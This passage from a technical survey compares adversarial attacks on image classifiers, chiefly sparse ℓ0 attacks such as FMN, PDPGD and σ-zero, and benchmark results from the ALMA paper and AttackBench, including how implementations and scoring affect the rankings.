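An ℓ0 attack tries to change as few of the image's values as possible, and it may change each one by as much as the pixel range allows. Gradient methods can't minimize the number of changed values directly, because this count stays the same when an existing change grows or shrinks a little, and jumps by 1 when the attack changes another value. The attack therefore has to choose which values to change, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. For example, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to pick just ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

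The ℓ0 ball is also not convex, unlike the balls of the other three norms. If one perturbation changes only the first entry and another changes only the second, their average changes both. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) identifies this non-convexity as an obstacle for programs that try to prove robustness. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that it also makes a naive version of PGD perform poorly.

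Gradients also predict the effect of sparse changes poorly, because each changed pixel changes by a large amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted and actual change in the margin when an attack adds one pixel at full strength. The correlation between the two was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

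### Counting entries or counting pixels

A pixel in a colour image has three entries, one each for red, green and blue, so an attack that changes every channel of four pixels changes 12 entries. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the pixel is the right unit for images. The PDPGD paper counts pixels, but the FMN paper counts entries, as do Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) in *σ-zero*, which introduces an ℓ0 attack of the same name. The two counts are equal only on greyscale images such as MNIST.

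Neither count can be converted into the other, since eleven changed entries can lie in as few as 4 pixels or as many as 11. Minimising pixels also doesn't penalise extra entries, because changing the other two channels of an already changed pixel doesn't raise the pixel count.

### Keeping the largest entries, or all entries above a threshold

FMN's ℓ0 version runs the usual loop with the ℓ0 projection, which keeps only the ε largest entries. Two parts of the general algorithm don't fit this norm. The initial estimate of ε uses the dual norm, which does not exist for p = 0. A 5% change in ε is less than one entry when ε is below 20, so an implementation has to round.

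PDPGD uses the proximal operator of the count. For a single entry v, keeping it adds τ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds v²/2. The operator therefore keeps the entry only if

|v| > √(2τ),

and leaves it unchanged if so. This is hard thresholding. (The formula that Matyasko and Chau print omits the absolute value.)

The example below applies both rules to a four-entry vector, then to the same vector with every entry halved. FMN may keep two entries, and PDPGD uses τ = 0.08, which gives a threshold of 0.4.

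| Vector | Two largest entries | Hard threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.5, 0.45, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0) | (0.9, −0.5, 0.45, 0) |
| (0.45, −0.25, 0.225, 0.05) | (0.45, −0.25, 0, 0) | (0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

FMN's rule always leaves two entries, even if the second is tiny or the third is nearly as large. With hard thresholding, the number left depends on the entries' sizes, so it fell from three to one when the vector shrank. So FMN can control the count directly, whereas PDPGD controls it only through the penalty weight, which the second player in its game adjusts.

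For colour images, PDPGD keeps or removes the changes to a pixel's three channels together. It keeps them if the largest change exceeds the threshold. The exact proximal step would instead compare the Euclidean length of the three changes with the threshold, because removing them adds half the squared length to the objective. With a threshold of 0.6, changes of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have length 0.87, so the exact step would keep them, but PDPGD removes them.

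Matyasko and Chau also tried replacing the count with the sum of |δᵢ|^(1/2) or |δᵢ|^(2/3), usually written ℓ1/2 and ℓ2/3. These lie between ℓ0 and ℓ1, and their proximal operators have closed forms. With τ = 0.08 again, the four operators do the following:

| Penalty | Sets entries to zero below | Turns 0.5 into |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| ℓ1/2 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| ℓ2/3 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| ℓ1 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

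The proximal operators for such relaxations set small entries exactly to zero, as the table shows. Cinà and colleagues object that the relaxations do not do this, which would be true if the attack used ordinary gradient steps. A better objection is that an attack using a relaxation minimises something other than the number of nonzero entries.

### σ-zero: a smooth count and an adaptive threshold

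σ-zero replaces the count with a function that has a useful gradient. The count equals the sum of sign(δᵢ)², and the attack approximates sign(δᵢ) by δᵢ/√(δᵢ² + σ), which gives

smooth count = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

With the default σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, one of 0.1 as 0.91, and one of 0.01 as 0.09. A smaller σ brings the function closer to the true count but makes it flatter everywhere except near zero.

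For an image with d entries, the attack minimises

max(m, 0) + [1 if the network is still right] + smooth count ÷ d,

where m is the margin. The smooth count divided by d is always below 1, so every misclassified image has a lower objective than every correctly classified one. This is why σ-zero has no penalty weight to search for.

The added 1 has no gradient, however, so it doesn't affect the steps. While the network is right, the steps follow the gradients of both the margin and the smooth count. The smooth count's gradient is at most 0.007 per entry on CIFAR-10, so the margin's gradient usually dominates, though it might not if the network's scores are extremely small. Once the network is wrong, only the smooth count has a gradient, and the attack concentrates on removing changes.

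The attack starts with δ = 0, a step size η of 1 and a threshold θ of 0.3. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
3. Move δ against this gradient by η, and clip the image to the pixel range.
4. Set every entry of δ with an absolute value below θ to zero.
5. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
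6. If the network misclassifies the image, raise θ by 0.01η, and save δ if it has the fewest nonzero entries so far. Otherwise, lower θ by 0.01η.

Line 4 is necessary because minimising the smooth count leaves many entries close to zero but not exactly zero. Line 6 adjusts the threshold the same way DDN and FMN adjust the norm.

In the two-pixel example without the box, the margin is 1 + 3δ1 + 4δ2, and changing one pixel is enough. The first step leads to (−0.75, −1). Both entries exceed the threshold θ in magnitude, and the network misclassifies the image, so θ rises to 0.31. In the second iteration, only the smooth count has a gradient, and it is steeper for the smaller entry. The step leads to (0.25, −0.58), and the threshold removes the first entry. The result, (0, −0.58), changes only one pixel, the minimum. That change is more than twice as large as the 0.25 needed, but ℓ0 counts only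 how many pixels change.

Each entry can move by at most η in one step. Once η is smaller than θ, an unchanged entry can no longer pass the threshold, so the attack can only remove entries from the set it has already chosen. Which entries it changes therefore depends mostly on the early iterations.

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm on two CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ1 adversarial training. (The labels in that table appear to be wrong, but the figures match these networks' main results.)

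| Version | Median entries, first network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 | 46 |
| No normalisation, fixed threshold | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

The threshold is essential, but adapting it made almost no difference when the attack normalised its gradient. Every version kept the smooth count, so the experiment didn't measure how much the smooth count contributes.

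### FMN and PDPGD against earlier sparse attacks

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with the ℓ0 version of Brendel–Bethge. The table lists the median number of entries changed in untargeted attacks, with FMN first in each cell.

| Network | Tuned per image | Tuned per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 7 / 7 | 9 / 12 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (Madry) | 9 / 8 | 33 / 152 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 15 / 15 | 18 / 52 |
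| MNIST, interval bound propagation | 5 / 94 | 15 / 145 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Madry) | 8 / 8 | 11 / 28 |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled data (Carmon) | 11 / 12 | 17 / 44 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 14 / 13 | 16 / 32 |

When both attacks were tuned for each image, their results were within one entry of each other on six of the seven networks. When each attack used one setting for the whole dataset, Brendel–Bethge's medians were at least twice FMN's on all three CIFAR-10 networks. Brendel–Bethge can evidently find very sparse perturbations, but only if the user tries several settings and starting images. FMN also converged faster on the Madry CIFAR-10 network, coming within 10% of its final result after 48 forward passes, compared with 497 for Brendel–Bethge.

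The PDPGD comparison counts changed pixels and reports means instead of medians. The strongest competing attack was usually CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and samples combinations of the pixels that affect those scores most. SparseFool builds on DeepFool and minimises the ℓ1 norm to obtain sparse changes.

| Network | SparseFool | Brendel–Bethge | CornerSearch | PDPGD, 10 starts | PDPGD, 100 starts |
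|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 12.45 | 7.66 | 8.74 | 7.01 | 6.76 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 249.06 | 11.29 | 3.85 | 4.27 | 3.82 |
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained | 21.35 | 15.14 | 17.28 | 12.28 | 11.72 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 17.73 | 6.80 | 3.98 | 3.16 | 2.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 9.09 | 9.60 | 5.76 | 4.38 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 27.46 | 9.78 | 6.50 | 5.07 | 4.60 |

PDPGD gave the best result in every row of the table with 100 starts and in all but one with 10. On CIFAR-10, it took 1,316 seconds with 10 starts, while CornerSearch took 23,603. On Restricted ImageNet, where CornerSearch needed too much memory to run, PDPGD with 10 starts reduced average robust accuracy to 28.75%, compared with 46.28% for Brendel–Bethge, the best of the other attacks. Brendel–Bethge is probably at a disadvantage on colour images because its ℓ0 step treats each channel separately.

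The means don't show that PDPGD is weak when the attacker can change only one pixel. In that setting, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 56.5% accuracy against CornerSearch and 67.2% against PDPGD with 100 starts, so PDPGD missed many images that a single pixel can flip. With five pixels, PDPGD did better, lowering accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 27.7% for CornerSearch. An evaluator can test single-pixel changes without gradients by setting each of the 1,024 pixels to each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 forward passes per image.

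### σ-zero's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Cinà and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 iterations, which for σ-zero, FMN and PDPGD means 2,000 forward and backward passes. All attacks changed entries independently. VFGA is an older attack that adds random noise to selected entries. Brendel–Bethge started from a misclassified image in the dataset. With its default start, it often stopped early and succeeded on only 14.7% of images on the first network below.

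| Network | Attack | Success within 50 entries | Median entries | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Carmon) | PDPGD | 42.5% | 63 | 0.64 s | 1.3 GB |
| | VFGA | 75.4% | 24 | 0.59 s | 11.7 GB |
| | FMN | 74.7% | 26 | 0.59 s | 1.3 GB |
| | Brendel–Bethge | 90.6% | 16 | 4.68 s | 1.6 GB |
| | σ-zero | 95.4% | 11 | 0.73 s | 1.5 GB |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | VFGA | 72.5% | 14 | 1.22 s | over 40 GB |
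| | FMN | 81.0% | 12 | 0.73 s | 0.7 GB |
| | Brendel–Bethge | 93.2% | 7 | 231.67 s | 0.7 GB |
| | σ-zero | 95.9% | 5 | 1.18 s | 0.8 GB |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | VFGA | 46.5% | 66 | 33.88 s | over 40 GB |
| | FMN | 47.2% | 58 | 4.28 s | 3.0 GB |
| | Brendel–Bethge | 59.8% | 31 | 178.06 s | 3.1 GB |
| | σ-zero | 65.1% | 23 | 5.72 s | 3.2 GB |

σ-zero found the sparsest perturbations on all three networks, in little more time than FMN. Compared with Brendel–Bethge, its advantage is mainly speed. On one of the ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the medians were 32 and 34, but σ-zero took 0.43 seconds per image and Brendel–Bethge 5.28. AttackBench also ranked σ-zero ahead of the other ℓ0 attacks.

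Part of σ-zero's lead over FMN comes from FMN's default settings. When Pintor and colleagues tuned FMN for each dataset, it changed a median of 17 entries on the same Carmon network, compared with 26 in the table. They got the median down to 11 by trying 12 combinations of settings and starting points for each image. σ-zero reached 11 in a single run with the same settings it used for every other network. The two studies used different numbers of test images, so small differences between their results mean little.

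The medians also include images that the network misclassifies unaltered, which count as zero. On one robust ImageNet network, σ-zero's median was 3 entries, fewer than on the ordinary ResNet-18. But that network classifies only 62.6% of unaltered images correctly, so 3 entries is roughly the 20th percentile among those images. The PDPGD means exclude images that are misclassified unaltered, which is another reason not to compare the two sets of figures.

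### Sparse attacks from 2025 and 2026

The attack by Heshmati and colleagues, ATOS, belongs with σ-zero because it also uses a smooth count. For each group of entries, it adds

1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group) ÷ 2σ²).

A group can be a single entry, the three channels of a pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels, and patches may overlap. If an attack makes large changes to all three channels of one pixel, the total is close to 3 when each entry is its own group and close to 1 when the pixel is the group. The same formula can therefore be used to minimise either the number of changed entries or the number of changed pixels. ATOS adds the smooth count to the cross-entropy loss with a user-set weight, along with a second penalty that limits the largest change. This is a compromise between sparsity and visibility, and it requires the penalty weights that σ-zero avoids.

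*A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) tests a general optimisation method on 100 MNIST images. Plain proximal gradient descent with the ℓ0 operator changed 17 pixels on average. The penalty method changed 11 with one inner solver and 29 with another, so the choice of solver mattered more than the penalty method. The test used one small network and did not compare against dedicated attacks such as FMN or σ-zero, so it is hard to say how competitive 11 is.

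The strongest recent results come from attacks with a fixed pixel budget. sPGD takes gradient steps on both the choice of pixels and their colours. Sparse-RS swaps random pixels, gives them random extreme colours and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. The ensemble sparse-AutoAttack combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sPGD. Users can find a minimum pixel count by repeating such attacks at different budgets. Binary search over 1 to 64 pixels takes about six runs.

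How σ-zero compares with these attacks depends on the test, and its lead when entries are counted doesn't guarantee that it changes close to the fewest pixels. When Cinà and colleagues allowed 100 changed entries on the robust ImageNet transformer, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images, the better version of sPGD on 66.3% and Sparse-RS on 45.9%. But *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels, and on its robust CIFAR-10 networks σ-zero and an ℓ0 version of PGD failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack. Sparse-AutoAttack also had more computation, with three attacks and 10,000 iterations.

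The same 2026 paper introduces GRS, which combines gradients with random search. At each step, it uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap in and out, with enough randomness to avoid repeatedly choosing the same few. It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's sign indicates, and keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, while using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

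The last rule mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. FMN, PDPGD and σ-zero also accept every step. They store the best perturbation but continue from the latest one, so a similar check might improve them too. The check would help most on networks with misleading gradients, such as those trained against sPGD. On these networks, sPGD failed on 75–84% of the images, while Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, failed on only 35–61%.

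## Comparing cost and tightness at equal budgets (2019–2026)

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce an attack, and each paper uses its own networks, budgets and settings. The broadest comparison of 2021 is in the ALMA paper, where Rony and colleagues ran the main attacks on ten networks and counted every pass through the networks. AttackBench later tested 20 attacks under the same limit. In both studies, the ranking depends partly on how one counts computation.

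### Passes per iteration

Iteration count is a poor measure of computation because some attacks do much more work per iteration than others. The table shows the work each attack does per iteration on a network with ten classes.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | the whole run repeats for each penalty weight |
| EAD (ℓ1 variant of Carlini–Wagner) | 2 | 1 | thresholding; the run repeats for each weight |
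| DDN | 1 | 1 | rescaling |
| FMN | 1 | 1 | projection onto a norm ball |
| ALMA | 1 | 1 | multiplier update, gradient of the distance |
| PDPGD | 1 | 1 | proximal operator, weight update |
| σ-zero | 1 | 1 | thresholding |
| FAB, untargeted | 2 | 10 (its authors count 1) | two projections onto a hyperplane |
| FAB, one target class | 2 | 1 | two projections onto a hyperplane |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1 | 1 | trust-region problem; search for a starting image before the run |
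| Auto-PGD | 1 | 1 | projection; the run repeats for each perturbation size |

Croce and Hein count about 300 passes for 100 iterations of FAB. Rony and colleagues measured 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes, four times as many, because FAB needs a gradient for every class. In Croce and Hein's own timings, FAB took nearly twice as long as PGD for the same nominal number of passes, which puts the amount of computation between the two counts.

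Rony and colleagues prefer counting passes to measuring running time because the count doesn't depend on the hardware or on how well the code is optimised. Adding forward and backward passes together also seems fair, since similar totals took similar times on one large CIFAR-10 network in AttackBench. FMN took 277 seconds for 2,000 passes (1,000 of each kind), and FAB took 288 seconds for 1,978 (360 forward and 1,618 backward).

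### Distance against the number of passes

A query-distortion curve plots the median distance an attack finds against the number of passes it uses. At a given budget, a lower curve means a tighter attack, but curves often cross. The points below come from the ALMA paper's ℓ1 attacks on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The pass counts combine forward and backward passes.

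| Attack | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 6.16 after 200 passes | 5.32 after 2,000 |
| FMN | 42.02 after 200 | 8.28 after 2,000 |
| FAB | 36.60 after 1,201 | 32.37 after 12,001 |
| EAD | 14.80 after 1,453 | 12.15 after 9,617 |

FMN has the largest median of the four in the short runs, but with 2,000 passes it beats EAD run for almost 10,000 passes.

Plotting such a curve for DDN or FMN requires a separate run at each budget, because their step sizes depend on the planned number of iterations.

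### The ℓ2 results

Rony and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images on four networks, and 1,000 images on each of three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. Each entry below gives the median distance, with the success rate in brackets if it was below 99.95%. Both figures are geometric means over the networks, so that the network with the largest distances doesn't dominate.

| Attack and iterations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward / backward passes on CIFAR-10 |
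|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | – (40.2%) | 0.40 | 0.57 (99.8%) | 7,976 / 7,974 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | – (40.2%) | 0.40 | 0.57 (99.8%) | 78,081 / 78,079 |
| DDN, 100 | 1.86 (98.5%) | 0.43 | 0.51 (99.7%) | 100 / 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 | 1.61 (99.8%) | 0.42 | 0.50 (99.9%) | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| FAB, 100 | 2.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 (99.7%) | 201 / 1,000 |
| FAB, 1,000 | 2.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 (98.9%) | 2,001 / 10,000 |
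| FMN, 100 | 2.10 (83.3%) | 0.43 (99.9%) | 0.38 (99.4%) | 100 / 100 |
| FMN, 1,000 | 1.77 (96.3%) | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.36 (99.6%) | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD with binary search | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5,345 / 5,321 |
| ALMA, 100 | 2.38 (99.7%) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 100 / 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

(The MNIST entries for FAB and FMN are recalculated from the results for single networks, because the paper's summary prints FMN's figures in FAB's rows.)

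On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack did no better with 78,000 forward passes than with 8,000. ALMA matched its median perturbation norm of 0.40 with 100 forward passes and improved on it with 1,000. DDN's perturbations were 7.5% larger after 100 passes.

Carlini–Wagner's success rate on MNIST was 40%, but it varied widely across the four networks. The attack succeeded on nearly every image for three of them and on 2.6% for CROWN-IBP, the network trained for verifiable robustness. DDN and ALMA tie on average on MNIST with 1,000 iterations, but their results on individual networks also differ widely. DDN's median perturbation norm was smaller on CROWN-IBP (0.97 against 1.26), while ALMA's was smaller on the TRADES network (1.55 against 1.91).

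ALMA's results for perceptual distances were more mixed. For the colour distance CIEDE2000, its median on CIFAR-10 was 0.78 with 1,000 forward passes, compared with 0.93 for a Carlini–Wagner attack that used about 6,700. For LPIPS, the Carlini–Wagner attack did better on CIFAR-10 (0.0047 against 0.0060), but ALMA did better on ImageNet (0.0113 against 0.0207).

### How a low median can hide failures

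The ℓ1 results show why the success rate belongs beside the median.

| Attack and iterations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward / backward passes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, 9 × 100 | 21.94 (97.2%) | 6.11 | 13.87 | 572 / 290 |
| EAD, 9 × 1,000 | 19.19 (97.8%) | 5.44 | 12.83 | 4,284 / 2,146 |
| FAB, 100 | 27.41 (99.8%) | 4.26 (96.6%) | 10.72 (88.8%) | 201 / 1,000 |
| FAB, 1,000 | 24.21 (99.8%) | 3.78 (99.0%) | 8.88 (89.1%) | 2,001 / 10,000 |
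| FMN, 100 | – (69.9%) | 3.64 (99.9%) | 8.43 (94.3%) | 100 / 100 |
| FMN, 1,000 | 7.34 (95.4%) | 3.54 (99.8%) | 7.58 (93.9%) | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| ALMA, 100 | 11.45 (99.9%) | 4.31 | 19.79 | 100 / 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | 7.16 | 3.69 | 12.10 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

On CROWN-IBP, FMN had a lower median distance than ALMA after 1,000 iterations (3.50 against 5.65), but it found no adversarial example for 11.6% of the images, while ALMA succeeded on all of them. The median only reflects the easier half of the images. Suppose two attacks are run on the same five images. The first finds distances of 1, 2 and 3 and fails on the other two images, while the second finds 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If failures count as infinite distances, the first has the lower median, 3 against 4. At a perturbation size of 6, however, robust accuracy is 40% under the first attack and zero under the second.

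A perfect success rate doesn't guarantee small perturbations either. On an ImageNet network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, ALMA succeeded on every image with a median perturbation size of 10.33, while FMN succeeded on 87.7% with a median of 4.16. For at least half of the images, FMN's perturbations were far smaller than ALMA's median. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image would give a better estimate of the minimum perturbation than either attack alone.

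FMN's success rate on ImageNet fell slightly when it ran for ten times as many iterations, which surprised Rony and colleagues. A longer run can therefore lower the median perturbation norm but fail on a few images for which the shorter run succeeded.

### Why published rankings disagree

On ImageNet, for example, DDN's median perturbation in the ALMA paper was about 40% larger than those of FAB, FMN and ALMA, yet AttackBench ranks DDN first there under ℓ2. DDN's optional rounding to 8-bit levels probably explains much of the disagreement. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.10 spread evenly changes each entry by about a fifteenth of a level, and rounding would erase it. AttackBench's best DDN results come from versions that apparently don't round. On CIFAR-10, these versions averaged 92.9% on AttackBench's optimality scale, explained below,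 against 88.5% for a version that rounds.

Restarts also matter. In the ALMA paper, Rony and colleagues ran FAB once per image, or once per target class on ImageNet, whereas Croce and Hein reported their strongest results with 100 starts. Tuning differs too. Rony and colleagues used one setting of ALMA for each distance and budget on all networks, while Matyasko and Chau tuned most attacks for each network.

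Faulty code can also distort a comparison. Rony and colleagues left out the Brendel–Bethge attack because its official code kept crashing, and where it did run, its medians were worse than FAB's. The paper that introduced the attack had reported it as the best or tied for best on every network under ℓ2. Rony and colleagues also tested PerC-AL, an earlier attack on the colour distance, whose median on CIFAR-10 was 2.72, compared with 0.78 for ALMA. PerC-AL's code computed both the distance and its gradient incorrectly, so this gap is not a fair measure of the method.

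### Fixed-budget attacks with a search over the size

A fixed-budget attack can also search for the smallest perturbation if it runs repeatedly at different perturbation sizes. AttackBench gives such attacks ten runs. Under ℓ2, it starts with a size of 1, then halves the size after a success or doubles it after a failure until both have occurred. Each remaining run uses the midpoint between the smallest size that succeeded and the largest that failed.

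If an image's true distance is 0.3, the attack should succeed at 1 and 0.5 and fail at 0.25. Seven more runs then narrow the interval's width from 0.25 to 0.002. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each has only about 100 steps. The search also relies on every run being right. If the attack fails at 0.4, the search rules out every smaller size, including 0.3.

Auto-PGD is competitive with the minimum-norm attacks. The ALMA paper tested the targeted version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and a binary search to a precision of 0.01. This attack had the smallest ℓ2 median on ImageNet and tied with ALMA on CIFAR-10, but it used at least five times as many passes. It did badly on the TRADES network, with a median of 3.36 after about 27,800 passes, compared with 1.55 for ALMA after 2,000.

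### How AttackBench measures an attack

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues tested every implementation on five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended, and 35 of the better implementations on four ImageNet networks. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. That comes to 650 combinations of implementation and network, although the paper reports 815.

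Each attack may make up to 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts the passes and stops the attack at the limit. It also keeps the best adversarial example seen so far, because many implementations return only the last one. All attacks use their default settings, except that Cinà and colleagues shortened most versions of Carlini–Wagner to fit the limit.

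The results for one attack and one network form a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. A stronger attack has less area under its curve. For comparison, the benchmark builds a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack's local optimality is then

(ρ·ε₀ − A) ÷ (ρ·ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the size at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero. Global optimality is the average of local optimality over the networks.

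Take five images, the first of which the network misclassifies without any change:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest known distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Attack's distance | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |

Here ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 4, so ρ·ε₀ is 3.2. The area under a curve equals the mean distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. This area is 2 for the reference and 2.3 for the attack, so the local optimality is (3.2 − 2.3)/(3.2 − 2) = 0.9/1.2, or 75%.

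In this example, the attack would still score 75% if it had failed on image 4 or needed a distance of 40 there. If image 5 had a distance of 40 for both the attack and the reference, the score would rise to 99%, even though the attack did no better on the other images. A single very robust image can therefore push all the scores towards 100%.

### Rankings by norm

The table lists the five best attacks for each norm, with their global optimality as a percentage. BIM is a form of PGD that starts from the original image, and Auto-PGD-T is the targeted version of Auto-PGD.

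| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2, PGD 66.7, PDPGD 39.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2, PDPGD 53.6, PGD 39.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4, Auto-PGD-T 85.4, EAD 72 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, Auto-PGD-T 94.8, ALMA 92.5, EAD 90.7 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, Auto-PGD-T 92.2, PDGD 91.7, FMN 90.8 | DDN 98.6, Auto-PGD-T 98.1, BIM 97.3, FMN 97.1, Auto-PGD 95.9 |
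| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD-T 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, BIM 94.6, PGD 93.2, PDPGD 90.8 | Auto-PGD-T 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2, BIM 98.0, Auto-PGD 97.0 |

(The EAD figure for CIFAR-10 is recalculated from the results for single networks, because the published row contains ALMA's numbers.)

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter follow-up, names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the attacks that consistently do best. This holds only within individual norms. σ-zero covers only ℓ0 and DDN only ℓ2, and PDPGD comes first or second in three of the eight lists but scores 39.3% under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 order on CIFAR-10 also means little, since only 2.1 points separate first place from fifth.

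One network strongly affects the CIFAR-10 averages. Cinà and colleagues deliberately included the defence by Xiao and colleagues, whose abrupt output jumps mask gradients. Under ℓ2, FAB scored about 1% on this network and between 86% and 97% on the other four. Its average over those four is 94.0%, second only to DDN's 95.3%, but including the fifth lowers the average to 75.4% and removes FAB from the list. FAB's rank is therefore not a good reason to dismiss it for networks with informative gradients.

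Carlini–Wagner performs better at 2,000 passes than its reputation suggests. Its best ℓ2 implementation scored 96.0% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, close to DDN's 98.0%, but only 58.2% on the network with a certified defence. PDGD, which is PDPGD without the proximal operator, averaged 91.7% under ℓ2, compared with 75.9% for PDPGD. The proximal operator is less useful under ℓ2, where the norm has a gradient everywhere except at zero, but this would not explain why PDPGD did worse.

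Brendel–Bethge came last or nearly last under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, mostly because its default search for a starting image failed. On the undefended network under ℓ2, it used 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it never took a gradient step. On the confidence-calibrated network, where it found starting images for most of the test set, it succeeded on 92% of images under ℓ∞ and scored 90.7%.

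Cinà and colleagues also looked for what the leading attacks share. Nearly all of them separate step length from gradient size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. The attacks differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show that either feature improves an attack.

### Running time and differences between implementations

Running times can differ even when attacks use the same number of passes. On the slowest CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, DDN, FMN and PDGD each took between 275 and 280 seconds. The original code for Auto-PGD took 709 seconds for slightly fewer passes, while the version in the library AdvLib took 277. Unlike the other libraries, AdvLib can test a different perturbation size for each image in a batch, which a search over sizes needs. On ImageNet under ℓ1, the original Auto-PGD gained 0.7 points over PDPGD but took three times as long.

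The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The table gives average ℓ2 optimality over the five CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from the per-network results.

| Attack | Strong implementation | Weak implementation |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.5% |
| FMN | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| PGD | TorchAttacks, 83.0% | AdvLib, 54.7% |
| Auto-PGD | original, 92.9% | ART, 71.5% |
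| Carlini–Wagner | AdvLib, 81.8% | TorchAttacks, 64.8% |

No library implements every attack well. AdvLib has many of the best implementations but the weakest ℓ2 version of PGD. Foolbox's FMN is weak under ℓ2 but as good as the original under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its ℓ2 version still succeeded on at least 93.8% of the images for every network, so a user would not notice the problem from the success rate.

Some differences between implementations of the same attack have simple causes. ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) runs Auto-PGD with five random starts by default, where the original uses one. The extra starts use up passes that the search needs to try smaller perturbations, and under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 optimality falls from 90.9% to about 26%. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner use separate backward passes for two class scores, although one pass through their difference would be enough.

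On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, since the two versions scored within about two points of each other on CIFAR-10.

Batching can also break an attack. TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD normally stopped after one forward pass without computing a gradient. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time under ℓ∞, it matched the original Auto-PGD, which ranked first at 98.5%.

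The extended version of the AttackBench paper lists five programming problems:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every starting image in the batch is misclassified.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
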